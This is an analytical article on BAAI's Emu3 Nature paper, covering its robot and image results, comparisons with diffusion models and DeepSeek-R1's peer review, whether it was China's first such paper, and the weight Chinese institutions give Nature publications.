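In the interview at Geopolitechs, Huang says that for the journal version's robot experiment, the team turned Emu3 into a model that also produces actions and tested it on CALVIN. He says it did as well as models designed for robotics, but gives no score. He adds that some other approaches need an extra stage of training on video.

*Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, a separate paper by Yuqi Wang, Xinghang Li and colleagues (2025), shows how such a conversion can work. It adapts Emu3 into a robot model called UniVLA. Xinlong Wang, who led the Emu3 project, co-wrote the paper. The team turned a robot arm's movements into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and placed them between the camera images in the sequence. The model then predicts the next movement as it would predict the next word.

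CALVIN tests models on 34 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with instructions given in chains of five. The score is the average number of tasks a model completes in a chain before failing. UniVLA scored 4.63 when it had trained in all four of CALVIN's environments, and 4.41 when the test environment was new to it. The best earlier models in the comparison scored 4.49 and 4.28.

Emu3's pretraining was not enough for this. When the researchers then trained the model only to predict movements, it completed 1.46 tasks on average. When they added an intermediate stage, training it to predict the coming images in 622,000 robot videos, it completed 4.61. When they skipped that stage but had the model predict images and movements together during the final training, it completed 4.42. If the *Nature* team did something similar, these results can be consistent with Huang's suggestion that Emu3 could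 manage without extra video training. With either method, the model had to learn to predict what the camera would see next, which supports BAAI's view that predicting images is useful for more than drawing.

### Whether next-token prediction is the best route

The preprint's results support the conclusion that a model trained only to predict tokens could roughly match good specialised systems of 2023 and 2024 at both generating and understanding images. Huang goes much further, calling the autoregressive approach "the only universal path" to handling every kind of data.

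Emu3's experiments cannot support that, because they compare finished systems that differ in size, training data and captions as well as in method. Finding out which method is better requires holding the other factors constant, as Zhou and colleagues did a month before the Emu3 preprint. They trained pairs of models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same amount of computation. One model in each pair used Chameleon's method of predicting image tokens. The other, Transfusion, predicted text tokens but generated images by diffusion, within a single transformer.

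Transfusion did better on every measure. At the largest size its FID was 16.8, against 29.6 for the token-based model. The authors estimate that it could match the token-based model's FID with about a thirty-fourth of the computation, and its score for how well pictures fit their prompts with about a third. Transfusion also did better on text, which both models handled in the same way. The authors suspect that image tokens compete with words for the model's capacity, or that diffusion leaves more of that capacity free. The Emu3 preprint reports no tests on text alone, so it is unclear whether using image tokens also made Emu3 worse at text.

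Zhou and colleagues tested Chameleon's recipe, not Emu3's. Emu3's recipe later proved much better at generating images, but Emu3 still did not overtake Transfusion. The preprint reports that Emu3 beat Transfusion on GenEval, 0.66 to 0.63, using rewritten prompts. With the original prompts, Emu3 scored only 0.54, although it benefited from synthetic captions and Transfusion did not. Emu3's one clear advantage is that it also generates video.

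Diffusion can evidently also handle robotics, which lies outside the "relatively narrow domain" of realistic pictures to which Huang assigns it. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a model that produces images and movements together by diffusion on discrete tokens. It scored 4.64 on CALVIN, practically the same as UniVLA's 4.63, without the earlier camera images that UniVLA used. Without those images, UniVLA scored 4.26. BAAI itself has since moved some way towards diffusion. According to *FlashAR* (2026), Emu3.5 can refine noisy blocks in parallel instead of generating long chains of single tokens.

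It is also unclear what a model gains from having everything in one sequence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence*, list interference and synergy between kinds of data among the open problems. Learning to draw might help a model understand pictures, or the two tasks might interfere with each other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) raises the same doubt about unified models, including Emu3. These models may have a shared representation that makes their answers and pictures agree, or they may only have two separate skills. Emu3's benchmarks could not settle this, since they tested drawing and understanding separately, and on separately trained versions of the model.

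## From preprint to journal

BAAI reportedly decided in February 2024 to build its next model on next-token prediction alone, and people inside and outside the team doubted this would work. They had some reason to doubt it, because both earlier Emu models had needed a diffusion model to make pictures.

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, told Wang Haonan and colleagues (王昊男, 2025) that the model had shown little at first, but that the team believed its route had a higher ceiling than the mainstream one. The interview was for *年轻人如何在人工智能领域展现才华*, a feature in the state newspaper People's Daily. He was talking about Emu3.5, but the two years of work he described began at about the time of the February decision. Directors tend to tell this kind of story after a success, so it doesn't show how serious the doubts were.

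### Sixteen months

The team posted the preprint on 27 September 2024, and BAAI presented the model to the public on 21 October. Between those dates, the description of Emu3 became grander. In the main text of the preprint, Xinlong Wang and colleagues call it a suite of multimodal models and write that it can "simulate some aspects" of the physical world. By the release, it was being described in Hua's report as a "native multimodal world model", and Wang Zhongyuan said it might let multimodal AI infrastructure converge on a single technical route. CGTN also quoted him on future uses in robot brains and self-driving cars.

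*Nature* published its version 16 months after the preprint. Zhidx's figure of more than two years is wrong, since even the February 2024 decision came slightly less than two years before publication.

Neither Jin's newspaper report nor Huang's interview gives a submission or acceptance date, so it is unclear how much of the 16 months the review took. BAAI may have spent part of that time on new experiments before submitting the paper. The best comparison is R1, a language model that the company DeepSeek trained to solve multi-step problems in mathematics and programming. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. The submission date below comes from the 2025 news report *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed*.

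| | Emu3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 27 September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Submission to *Nature* | Not reported | 14 February 2025 |
| Publication in *Nature* | 28 or 29 January 2026 | 17 September 2025 |
| From preprint to publication | 16 months | 8 months |

In the same news report, Zhu Xiaohu, an AI safety researcher in Shanghai, predicts that R1's publication will become "a template" for Chinese technology firms. BAAI was probably not following that template, because it had most likely submitted Emu3 before the R1 paper came out. The two papers were published only four months apart, and R1 took seven months from submission to publication.

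### What changed between the versions

The preprint was titled "Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", echoing "Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. The *Nature* title, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", names the method and the subject but drops the claim that nothing else is needed.

The main claim may also have become more modest. The preprint's abstract describes Emu3 as "surpassing" SDXL and LLaVA-1.6, whereas Geopolitechs describes the journal paper as showing performance "comparable to" that of specialised models. The second wording fits the 2024 results better, because the lead over LLaVA-1.6 was small. But that wording comes from the newsletter's summary, and Huang still speaks of "flagship-level performance" in the interview below it. It is also unclear whether a referee, an editor or the team wanted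 the new title.

Huang says the journal version also includes the robot test on CALVIN, which has no counterpart in the preprint's main text. It seems to add interleaved output too, in which text and pictures alternate, as in a recipe with an illustration for every step. Jin writes that Emu3 can add a written description to each picture in a series, like a comic strip, and Geopolitechs mentions "multimodal interactive content generation". In the preprint, each pretraining example for generation or description pairs one caption with one image or video, so the team presumably had to train the model further on documents that mix text and pictures to get alternating output.

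The evidence for interleaving is weaker than the evidence for the robot test. Jin's article also discusses Emu3.5, which BAAI promotes for long illustrated sequences, and mentions that the approach could decode brain signals. Jin may therefore have credited Emu3 with one of its successor's abilities. Neither Jin nor Geopolitechs gives a score for either addition or reports whether the older comparisons changed.

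### What referees can test

A journal's referees read the manuscript and its supplementary material and send criticisms through the editor. The authors respond, revise the text and sometimes run new experiments. When a paper presents an AI model, referees can check whether it describes the method fully enough for others to follow, whether it compares the model with suitable rivals on equal terms, what it discloses about data and cost, and whether its claims go beyond its results.

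The Emu3 preprint left the referees plenty to ask about. They could have requested GenEval scores for SDXL with the same expanded prompts as Emu3, VBench scores for Emu3's video clips before two other networks stabilized and upscaled them, or a comparison with a diffusion model trained on the same data. The Chinese reports do not describe the referees' requests, so acceptance by *Nature* does not prove that the team fixed any of these weaknesses.

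Referees do not normally repeat the training. Repeating R1's would have cost about $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Money alone would not have been enough to repeat Emu3's, because some of its images came from BAAI's own unpublished data, and the preprint's section on pretraining gives the learning rate and sequence lengths but not the number of tokens or the amount of computation.

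Running a finished model to see whether it reaches the reported scores takes far less computing than training one. Anyone can do this with Emu3 and R1, because BAAI and DeepSeek released the weights. By the day *Nature* published the R1 paper, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. This check was possible before either paper appeared in the journal and did not depend on journal publication.

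Acceptance also does not mean that a model is still competitive. Referees can ask for comparisons with newer models, but other laboratories release more during revision and after publication.

### The review of DeepSeek-R1

Eight experts reviewed the R1 paper. In response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and explained more about its technical details, the kinds of data it was trained on and its safety. The supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time.

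The hardest issue was whether R1 had learned from a competitor. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' output. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which contains text written by AI. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders had to judge the answer by its plausibility. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the answer was as convincing as anything one could see in a publication. The best evidence came from work outside the review. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he pointed out that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it worked without such copying.

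Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its methods. The review had softened DeepSeek's language, but in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* he still objected to how people interpret R1's output. Before answering, R1 writes out what looks like a train of thought. DeepSeek reported that words such as "wait" became more frequent in these passages during training, and took this as a sign of reflection. In training, however, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns credit for every token that led to it, including detours and dead ends. Kambhampati therefore doubts that the written steps show how the model reached its answer.

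He also warned that a fixed set of test questions cannot show whether a model is reasoning or remembering, because the answers may have been in its training data. Emu3's image-understanding scores also come from fixed tests, and some of the test material may have been in its web training data.

A researcher in AI governance criticized the R1 study more sharply in a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained the commentary in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic writes that the main text of the R1 paper covers the origin of the training data in one sentence, which attributes it all to the internet. The 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not exactly where they came from, how the company collected them or whether copyright applied. The critic also complains that the safety tests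 were static and that the paper does not discuss who is responsible for harmful output.

The complaint about data is the most serious of these, because without the data nobody can check for copied answers or leaked test questions. Responsibility for harmful output is a matter of law and policy, so referees assessing a training method could reasonably leave it aside.

Emu3's preprint has a similar gap. It explains in detail how the team filtered the data. For example, the team discarded images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and used an automatic score for beauty with a threshold of 5.5. The preprint also names the public collections the team used to train the tokenizer. But it describes the main image collection only as a mixture of open web data, AI-generated images and in-house data, and doesn't give the share of each. If *Nature*'s referees treated Emu3 as they had treated R1, they probably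 obtained a fuller description of the data but not the data itself.

### Why BAAI went to a journal

AI researchers mostly publish outside journals. Of the first 40 entries in the Emu3 preprint's alphabetical reference list, 20 are preprints, 15 are conference papers, five are web pages or company reports, and none is a journal article. The main reason is speed. The Emu3 team could compare its model with Transfusion, whose preprint was only a month old. The big conferences use referees, but they work to fixed dates and usually decide within months. Companies often post technical reports without peer review, and academics have criticised these reports for a lack of rigour, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed*.

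*Nature* would like to change this. When it published R1, it praised DeepSeek in an editorial headed "Bring us your LLMs" (large language models), according to the same news report. The editors argued that independent referees help to establish whether a model does what its makers say and act as a check on hype.

Huang gave a different reason. His interviewer asked why BAAI had chosen *Nature*, given that top journals usually prefer fundamental science and Huang describes large models as technology. Huang replied that he hoped "to correct the biases of traditional natural science". Natural scientists study things that already exist and look for the laws behind them, he said, but somebody has to build an AI system before anyone can study it. He compared large models to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew before aerodynamics was mature. If researchers had to understand everything first,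 he said, they might not have AI in 300 years. He added that he used to think like the people he was criticising.

The R1 paper partly supports Huang. *Nature* published it because DeepSeek had evidence that its training method worked, although nobody could explain how R1 works internally. But its publication also suggests the bias was weaker than he implies, at least at *Nature*, which had accepted engineered systems long before, including Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016.

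Huang's argument also supports less than he claims for Emu3. An aeroplane in the air proves that its design can fly, and Emu3's results likewise prove that next-token prediction can produce pictures, video and answers about images. But Huang also says that the robot test "once again proves that autoregression is a universal logic". One working system can't establish a general law of this kind, which he himself says should come later.

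Huang and Wang Zhongyuan also value the publication for reasons that are in tension. Wang takes it as the academic world's endorsement of BAAI's technical route, which assumes that the journal's standards are right for judging such work, while Huang submitted the paper to change those standards. BAAI could have wanted both, but the more biased the standards were, the less the endorsement is worth.

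### Whether the results were old on arrival

One objection to publishing a model in a journal is that the results are out of date when they appear. SDXL, the main rival in the preprint's image tests, was about 30 months old by January 2026. The model in *Nature* was also no longer BAAI's best. Three months earlier, BAAI had released Emu3.5, which has 34 billion parameters instead of 8 billion and was trained on 790 years of video instead of 15, according to figures Wang Zhongyuan gave People's Daily.

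R1 was less outdated by the time it was published, partly because its review was quicker. Sun said then that it was still very competitive. On a test of scientific tasks that she and her colleagues ran, it had one of the best balances of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model.

One answer to the objection is that a method may stay useful after its scores are obsolete. Sun thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models (training by reward, as with R1) might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Emu3 had a smaller influence of the same kind, since the UniVLA team turned it into a robot model in 2025. The argument is sound, but it gives little support to the value of journal publication, because in both cases other researchers took up the method from the preprint and the released model, months before *Nature* published either paper.

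It is uncertain how long Emu3's method, next-token prediction, will last, even at BAAI. In June 2026 Wang Zhongyuan told Dong and other journalists that next-token prediction had been the core of the language-model era, but that a world model has to predict the next physical state. He said that vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, are among those that learn the world as language describes it and do not capture physical consequences. In the *Nature* paper, Huang calls the robot version of Emu3 a vision-language-action model. Predicting tokens and predicting states may still be compatible, because Emu3.5, which BAAI says predicts states, also generates tokens.

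## Whether Emu3 was the first

Jin calls Emu3 the first original large-model result led by a Chinese research institution to appear in *Nature*'s main journal. That is true if five premises are true:

1. The paper appeared in *Nature* itself, not in a sister journal.
2. Emu3 is a large model.
3. BAAI is a research institution.
4. BAAI led the work.
5. No earlier paper meets all four of these conditions.

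Emu3 meets the four conditions on any reasonable reading. The only real doubt is whether an earlier paper also meets them, which depends on how broadly one defines "large model" and "research institution".

### The conditions Emu3 meets

Every two months, Wuhan University's library lists the papers in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* that list a mainland Chinese institution first. The list for January and February, *2026年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(一)* (2026), places Emu3 in issue 8101 of *Nature*, pages 327 to 333. That issue came out in February, two weeks after the paper went online, which probably explains why Geopolitechs dates the paper to February.

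The restriction to the main journal excludes some earlier work. In 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper by Tsinghua researchers on the "densing law", which holds that language models' ability per parameter increases over time. The paper presents a finding about large models rather than a new model, but Jin's wording covers any original large-model result, which can include such a finding. This paper would have come before Emu3 if sister journals counted and universities counted as research institutions.

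BAAI had also published in a *Nature* sister journal before Emu3. In 2024 *Nature Computational Science* published BAAI's simulation of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. The simulation reproduces the nervous system and body of one animal and doesn't learn from broad data, so it isn't a large model and wouldn't refute Jin's claim even if sister journals counted.

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on text, images and video. BAAI's WuDao 2.0 had about 200 times as many parameters, but AI researchers routinely call models of Emu3's size large, as does the title of the *Nature* paper. BAAI is a research institution even on the strict reading, because it fits the science ministry's definition of a new-type institution.

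Wuhan University's list is further evidence that BAAI led the work. It gives BAAI as the journal paper's "first completing institution", which is usually how China decides whose paper it is. Peking University counted Emu3 among its own papers, but it evidently uses a looser measure. It also counted papers on a flexible chip and a 78-qubit processor, and Wuhan University lists Tsinghua and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the first institutions for those.

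### Three earlier papers

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to refuting the claim. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, four months before Emu3, and R1 is a large model by any definition. Wuhan University's *2025年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(五)* (2026) lists the DeepSeek team as the first institution. The paper fails only one condition, because DeepSeek is a company, or a "startup", as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Top 10 News for S&T Advances of China for the Year 2025* (2026) puts it. Excluding companies is legitimate, but it makes Emu3 a first only among Chinese institutions that aren't companies, not for Chinese AI as a whole.

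The other two candidates are weather models, and *Nature* published both on 5 July 2023. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents Pangu-Weather, a global forecasting model. All six authors worked at Huawei Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Huawei. The model takes 69 quantities describing the atmosphere at each point of a grid and estimates the same quantities for a later time. They are temperature, humidity, two components of wind and a measure of pressure-level height, each at 13 levels, plus four quantities at the surface.

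Pangu-Weather consists of four neural networks, which look 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. To forecast 56 hours ahead, the system runs the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice, using each result as the input for the next step. Combining the networks this way takes fewer steps, so less error builds up. The loop resembles how Emu3 generates a picture, but Pangu-Weather produces continuous physical quantities rather than tokens from a vocabulary. In tests on past weather data, its error in one standard five-day forecast was 11 per cent lower than that of the European weather centre's system, the leading conventional one.

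Huawei claimed a first of its own in Huawei Cloud's *Prestigious science journal Nature publishes paper about Pangu Weather AI Model* (2023). Citing Nature Index, a database of research output, the company said the paper was the first in *Nature* written solely by employees of a Chinese technology company. China Daily repeated the claim. Huawei's claim and BAAI's can both be true, because each covers only one type of institution.

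The second weather model, NowcastNet, challenges Jin's claim more strongly because it came from a university. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model uses radar images to predict heavy rain up to three hours ahead. One network carries the existing pattern of rain forward, following a physical conservation law, and estimates where the rain will strengthen or weaken. A second network adds local detail, down to one or two kilometres. In a blind comparison of forecasts from NowcastNet and the leading alternatives, 62 Chinese meteorologists ranked NowcastNet first in 71 per cent of cases.

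Tsinghua University is listed first of the three institutions on the NowcastNet paper, ahead of the China Meteorological Administration and the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua's *Prof. Wang Jianmin and Assoc. Prof. Long Mingsheng's Published NowcastNet in Nature* (2023) credits the model to a team at its School of Software. NowcastNet therefore meets the conditions on the journal and on leadership. If a university counts as a research institution and a rain-forecasting network counts as a large model, Jin's claim is false, because NowcastNet appeared in *Nature* two and a half years before Emu3.

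### Whether weather models count

Chinese writers do call such systems large models. *人工智能大模型为精准天气预报带来新突破* ("AI large models bring new breakthroughs to accurate weather forecasting") uses Pangu-Weather as its main example. Bi and colleagues themselves write that their system reveals the potential of "large pre-trained models" for various uses.

The evidence for NowcastNet is weaker. *NowcastNet_Earth*, a third-party Hugging Face page for people who want to run the model, describes it as a large model published in the main edition of *Nature*, but the research team calls it a "nonlinear nowcasting model".

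Pangu-Weather's small size is a reason not to include it. Each of its four networks has about 64 million parameters, for a total of about 256 million, roughly a thirtieth of Emu3's. It looks bigger when measured by the computing used to train it. Training each network took 192 graphics processors about 16 days, so training all four took the equivalent of one processor running for more than 33 years.

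Training data are a better test, and by that test neither Pangu-Weather nor NowcastNet is a large model. A large model in the usual sense learns from broad data and can then do many tasks. Pangu-Weather learned only from 39 years of weather records. Its forecasts have several uses, including tracking tropical cyclones, but every use depends on predicting the atmosphere. NowcastNet is even narrower because it learned only from radar observations of rain.

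Jin's article also suggests this narrow meaning, since it traces Emu3 back to OpenAI's GPT models and doesn't mention scientific forecasting. Zhidx, Geopolitechs and Dong must also have had it in mind, because they rank BAAI second after DeepSeek. If weather models counted, Huawei and Tsinghua would both come before DeepSeek, and BAAI would be fourth at best.

Official Chinese usage also favours the strict reading of "research institution". Government documents often use the phrase "universities and research institutions", which would be redundant if research institutions included universities. But many people would call Tsinghua a research institution, and a newspaper reader has no reason to think of the official phrase.

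The table applies Jin's claim to the three earlier papers under each combination of readings.

| "Large model" | "Research institution" | DeepSeek-R1 | Pangu-Weather | NowcastNet | Jin's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose only | Institutes only | Company | Company, wrong kind of model | University, wrong kind of model | Holds |
| General-purpose only | Institutes and universities | Company | Company, wrong kind of model | Wrong kind of model | Holds |
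| Single-purpose too | Institutes only | Company | Company | University | Holds |
| Single-purpose too | Institutes and universities | Company | Company | Meets every condition | Fails |

The claim is false only if one reads both terms broadly. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the better known of the two weather models, is not a counterexample under any reading, because Huawei is a company, not a research institution.

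Dong's "completed independently" holds even on the broadest reading, at least against these three papers, because NowcastNet involved researchers from three institutions and the China Meteorological Administration supplied its Chinese radar data. But that wording also fits Emu3 less well. Zhidx's version, that Emu3 was China's first *Nature* paper on multimodal large models, is safer. R1 isn't multimodal, and neither are the weather models, since Pangu-Weather works only with atmospheric measurements and NowcastNet only with radar images. Zhidx got other details about Emu3 wrong, but its wording on this point is better than the national newspaper's.

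### Other possible predecessors

Three cases cannot prove that no other paper came first. Wuhan University's lists allow a wider check for the second half of 2025. *2025年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(四)* (2025) has 34 *Nature* papers for July and August, the next list has 26 for September and October, and *2025年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(六)* (2026) has 20 for November and December. Of these 80 papers, only DeepSeek's has a title about a general-purpose large model. The January papers add only Emu3 as a candidate. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the institute most like BAAI, is not the first institution on any of these papers.

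Several of the 80 papers involve machine learning. Shanghai Jiao Tong University led one on materials that control heat radiation, and Fudan University led one on a glasses-free 3D display. Nanjing Normal University is listed first on a paper about a neural network that predicts which substances an enzyme will act on. Few people would call that network a large model, but if the broad reading counts NowcastNet, which forecasts rain, as a predecessor, there is no obvious reason to exclude the enzyme network.

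The lists give only titles, and a paper could describe a large model without naming it in the title. They also leave out Hong Kong and show only the first institution for each paper. This last limit matters little here, because Jin's claim is about who led the work.

The evidence is less direct for the years before July 2025. If Zhidx, Geopolitechs and Dong are right that DeepSeek was the first Chinese large-model team in *Nature*, no Chinese university or institute had published a general-purpose model there before September 2025. That would leave only the four months between DeepSeek's paper and BAAI's, which the lists cover. However, all three reports may have taken the ranking from BAAI, which has an interest in the claim. Still, a Chinese institute's language model in *Nature* would have drawn wide attention at any time since ChatGPT appeared, and DeepSeek's paper would then not have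 seemed new. An earlier general-purpose model is therefore unlikely.

A single-purpose model from a research institute is harder to rule out. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences often publish in *Nature*, and many scientists now train neural networks on their own data. One borderline case is TIMES, a 2025 *Nature* cover story about a system that uses the arrangement of immune cells in a tumour to predict whether liver cancer will return after surgery. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China developed this "AI-powered" system with collaborators. The university belongs to the Academy, so it is arguably both a university and part of a research institution. TIMES would refute Jin's claim only if "large model" covered nearly every medical AI system, which would make the term too broad to be useful.

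The claim is best supported for general-purpose models. For single-purpose models, no known case contradicts it if universities don't count as research institutions, but an overlooked paper from a research institute could disprove it.

### The claim about every kind of research

Geopolitechs told English-speaking readers that no Chinese research institute had published in *Nature*'s main edition before. As written, that is false. For July and August 2025 alone, Wuhan University's list includes six *Nature* papers with a Chinese research institute as the first institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' National Astronomical Observatories led a study of volcanic rock from the far side of the Moon, and the Academy's deep-sea institute led one on animals living at the bottom of ocean trenches. A high-pressure research centre in Beijing led another, on making a hexagonal form of diamond.

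Limiting the comparison to young institutes like BAAI does not support the claim either. Like BAAI, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing dates from 2018 and has strong state support. In late 2025 it led a *Nature* paper on how ketamine and electroconvulsive therapy relieve depression. Wuhan University lists the paper for November and December.

The missing words "on a large model" matter more in English than they would in Chinese, because many foreign readers don't know how much Chinese institutes publish. A reader who took the sentence literally would think that Chinese research institutes had only just started publishing in *Nature*, but their work appears there nearly every week. In January and February 2026, mainland institutions led 44 of the journal's 244 research papers and reviews, or 18 per cent.

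### Chinese papers after Emu3

Through April 2026, no other general-purpose large model from a Chinese research institution had followed Emu3 into the main journal, as should have happened if Emu3 opened it to such models. Wuhan University's *2026年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(二)* (2026) lists another 44 *Nature* papers for March and April, and none has a title indicating a new language or multimodal model.

Two papers come close to contradicting the claim. One, led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an "agentic system" that diagnoses rare diseases and shows the reasoning behind its answers. Such systems use a language model to plan steps and call on databases and other tools. The paper is arguably a large-model result, but it applies such models to medicine and doesn't introduce a new one, and it comes from a university.

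The other paper, from the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences, describes a machine-learning model that forecasts aerosols, the fine particles in the air, worldwide. The academy is a research institute even by the strictest definition, and the model belongs to the same family as Pangu-Weather. Both papers appeared in issue 8106, five weeks after the issue with Emu3. If the aerosol paper had come out two or three months earlier, Jin's claim would have been wrong for anyone who counts weather models as large models, whether or not they count universities as research institutions.

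Whether any Chinese research institution published such a model in *Nature* before or after Emu3 therefore depends on which models count. If single-purpose models count, a second Chinese research institute did so within weeks of BAAI, but Tsinghua may have done so in 2023, before either of them. If only general-purpose models count, Emu3's claim to be first is much stronger, and no other Chinese research institution had followed it by the end of April.

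## Reception in China and the weight given to a Nature paper

Chinese coverage of the Emu3 paper relied heavily on BAAI's own account of it. In its headline, Guangming Daily credits Chinese scientists with building a "general-purpose brain" for AI, and Jin opens the article by asking whether the AI that chats, draws and moves is three separate systems or one brain with three functions. Jin presents the paper as a new direction towards artificial general intelligence that can "see clearly, think things through and act steadily". The one-brain image fits Emu3's architecture better than the finished models, since BAAI trained separate versions for drawing, answering questions and controlling a robot.

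Huang Tiejun is the only person Jin quotes by name. Jin attributes other remarks to members of the team and to *Nature*'s editors, who reportedly consider Emu3 important for building scalable, unified multimodal systems. Jin doesn't name an editor or give a source for this. The editors chose to publish the paper, so their praise adds little beyond that decision. Jin includes no comment from researchers outside the project, even on Huang's claim that humanity now knows how to make different kinds of intelligence emerge within one system. A specialist in diffusion models would probably have disputed that claim.

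Zhidx described Emu3 as a risky bet on next-token prediction, made despite doubts inside and outside BAAI. Only people close to the institute could have described the internal doubts. The site's errors about Kling and Gen-3 and about the time to publication also made the institute look better.

At its June 2026 conference, BAAI presented the paper as part of its own history. Leiphone's report calls Emu a "landmark milestone" in the move from the WuDao models to a newer series and credits the work with "numerous records" among Chinese multimodal models, but lists none. Much of this text evidently came from BAAI, because Dong's article, published five days later on another site, has some of the same sentences almost word for word, including one that calls BAAI the first Chinese research institution to propose and pursue world models. The agreement between the two articles therefore does not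 confirm what they report.

Wang Zhongyuan himself called the paper an academic endorsement of BAAI's route. That overstates what happened, because a few referees and editors approved one manuscript, and other researchers may still prefer another route. Wang told Dong and other journalists that BAAI had essentially made the multimodal route work by early 2026 and would leave the rest to industry. In Jiemian News' *专访智源王仲远* (2026), he said that BAAI no longer did any research purely on language models and that its future lay in world models.

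Published Chinese criticism of the Emu3 paper is hard to find. DeepSeek-R1, which was on *Nature*'s cover and had far more users, did attract some. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* asks what standards apply when a journal publishes a large model as a scientific achievement, a question that applies equally to Emu3. The scarcity of published objections doesn't show that Chinese researchers accept Huang's larger claims.

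### Why a Nature paper counts for so much

From the 1990s, the Chinese government told researchers to aim for international journals in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a database of citations between papers. Universities and funders then used its figures to decide on hiring, promotion, awards and funding, according to the LSE Impact Blog (2020), and many institutions paid authors cash for each paper.

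One of these figures was the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Every paper in a journal shares the same impact factor, so a new paper earns credit before anyone has cited it or tried to repeat its results. This made publication in *Nature* exceptionally valuable. Papers in a few elite journals could get an assistant professor promoted straight to full professor, or help a researcher become a dean or even a university president.

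In February 2020, China's science and education ministries issued two documents against judging research by papers alone. *The End of Publish or Perish?*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, translates the Chinese term for this as the "papers only" climate. According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020), the ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for publications and not to hire or promote anyone solely on the number of papers or citations. Institutions could therefore still use papers as one criterion among several.

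Change was slow at first. Two years later, Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* (2022) reported academics' view that the government had done little to advance its goals.

By 2026, Chinese institutions had adopted more concrete measures. Li (2026), in *Funding focus moving away from journal fees*, reports that Tsinghua University now asks its academics for up to five papers, books or patents that best represent their level. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, requires at least 20 per cent of the representative papers from projects funded since 2025 to appear in Chinese journals. Since March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences has refused to use its academic funds or central government money to pay publication fees in 30 international open-access journals, including *Nature Communications*,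 a sister title of *Nature*. Cost was one reason, since Chinese researchers spent $909 million on such fees in 2024.

These measures discourage publishing large numbers of papers, but they don't make a single *Nature* paper less valuable and may make it more so. A researcher who can submit only five works will want each to impress assessors from other fields, who may not know the leading AI conferences but will know *Nature*. The funder's rule also allows up to 80 per cent of a project's representative papers to be in foreign journals.

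### How officials and institutions still count

Chinese institutions commonly abbreviate *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* as CNS. In its lists of papers from the three, Wuhan University's library describes them as the journals with the highest academic reputation and notes how many of the papers are the university's own. Officials who discourage counting papers at universities still count them to measure the country's progress. *中国CNS论文数量比四年前增加125%* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Dou Xiankang, the head of the National Natural Science Foundation, told a forum in September 2026 that China had published 125 per cent more CNS papers in 2025 than in 2021.

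China's share depends on which author or institution gets the credit:

| Measure | Period | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland institution listed first, *Nature* only | January–April 2026 | 88 of 489 papers, 18% | Wuhan University |
| Mainland institution listed first, all three journals | January–April 2026 | 184 of 940 papers, 20% | Wuhan University |
| Last corresponding author, all three journals | 2026, to September | 20% (United States 47%) | Zheng |
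| Chinese first or joint first author, all three journals | 2026, to September | 45% | Zheng |

The last corresponding author usually heads the research group, and the first author usually did most of the practical work. The highest figure probably includes many Chinese researchers in laboratories abroad. The other two figures for all three journals are close, although Dou and the library used different methods, so a fifth is a reasonable estimate of the share of these journals' papers that China leads.

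Of the 184 papers, BAAI led one and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led 41. *Nature* papers from China are no longer rare. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, said there were very few when she joined the publisher as an editor, but more than 200 papers in 2025 had corresponding authors from China, according to Xinhua's *连续霸榜自然指数彰显中国科研跃升势头* (2026). The Emu3 paper was notable for its subject and for the kind of institution that led it.

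Rankings are another reason institutions want such papers. In Nature Index's June tables (2026), China's output had risen 22.4 per cent in a year, and nine of the top ten institutions were Chinese. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, owns the index, but other companies publish 84 per cent of the journals it covers.

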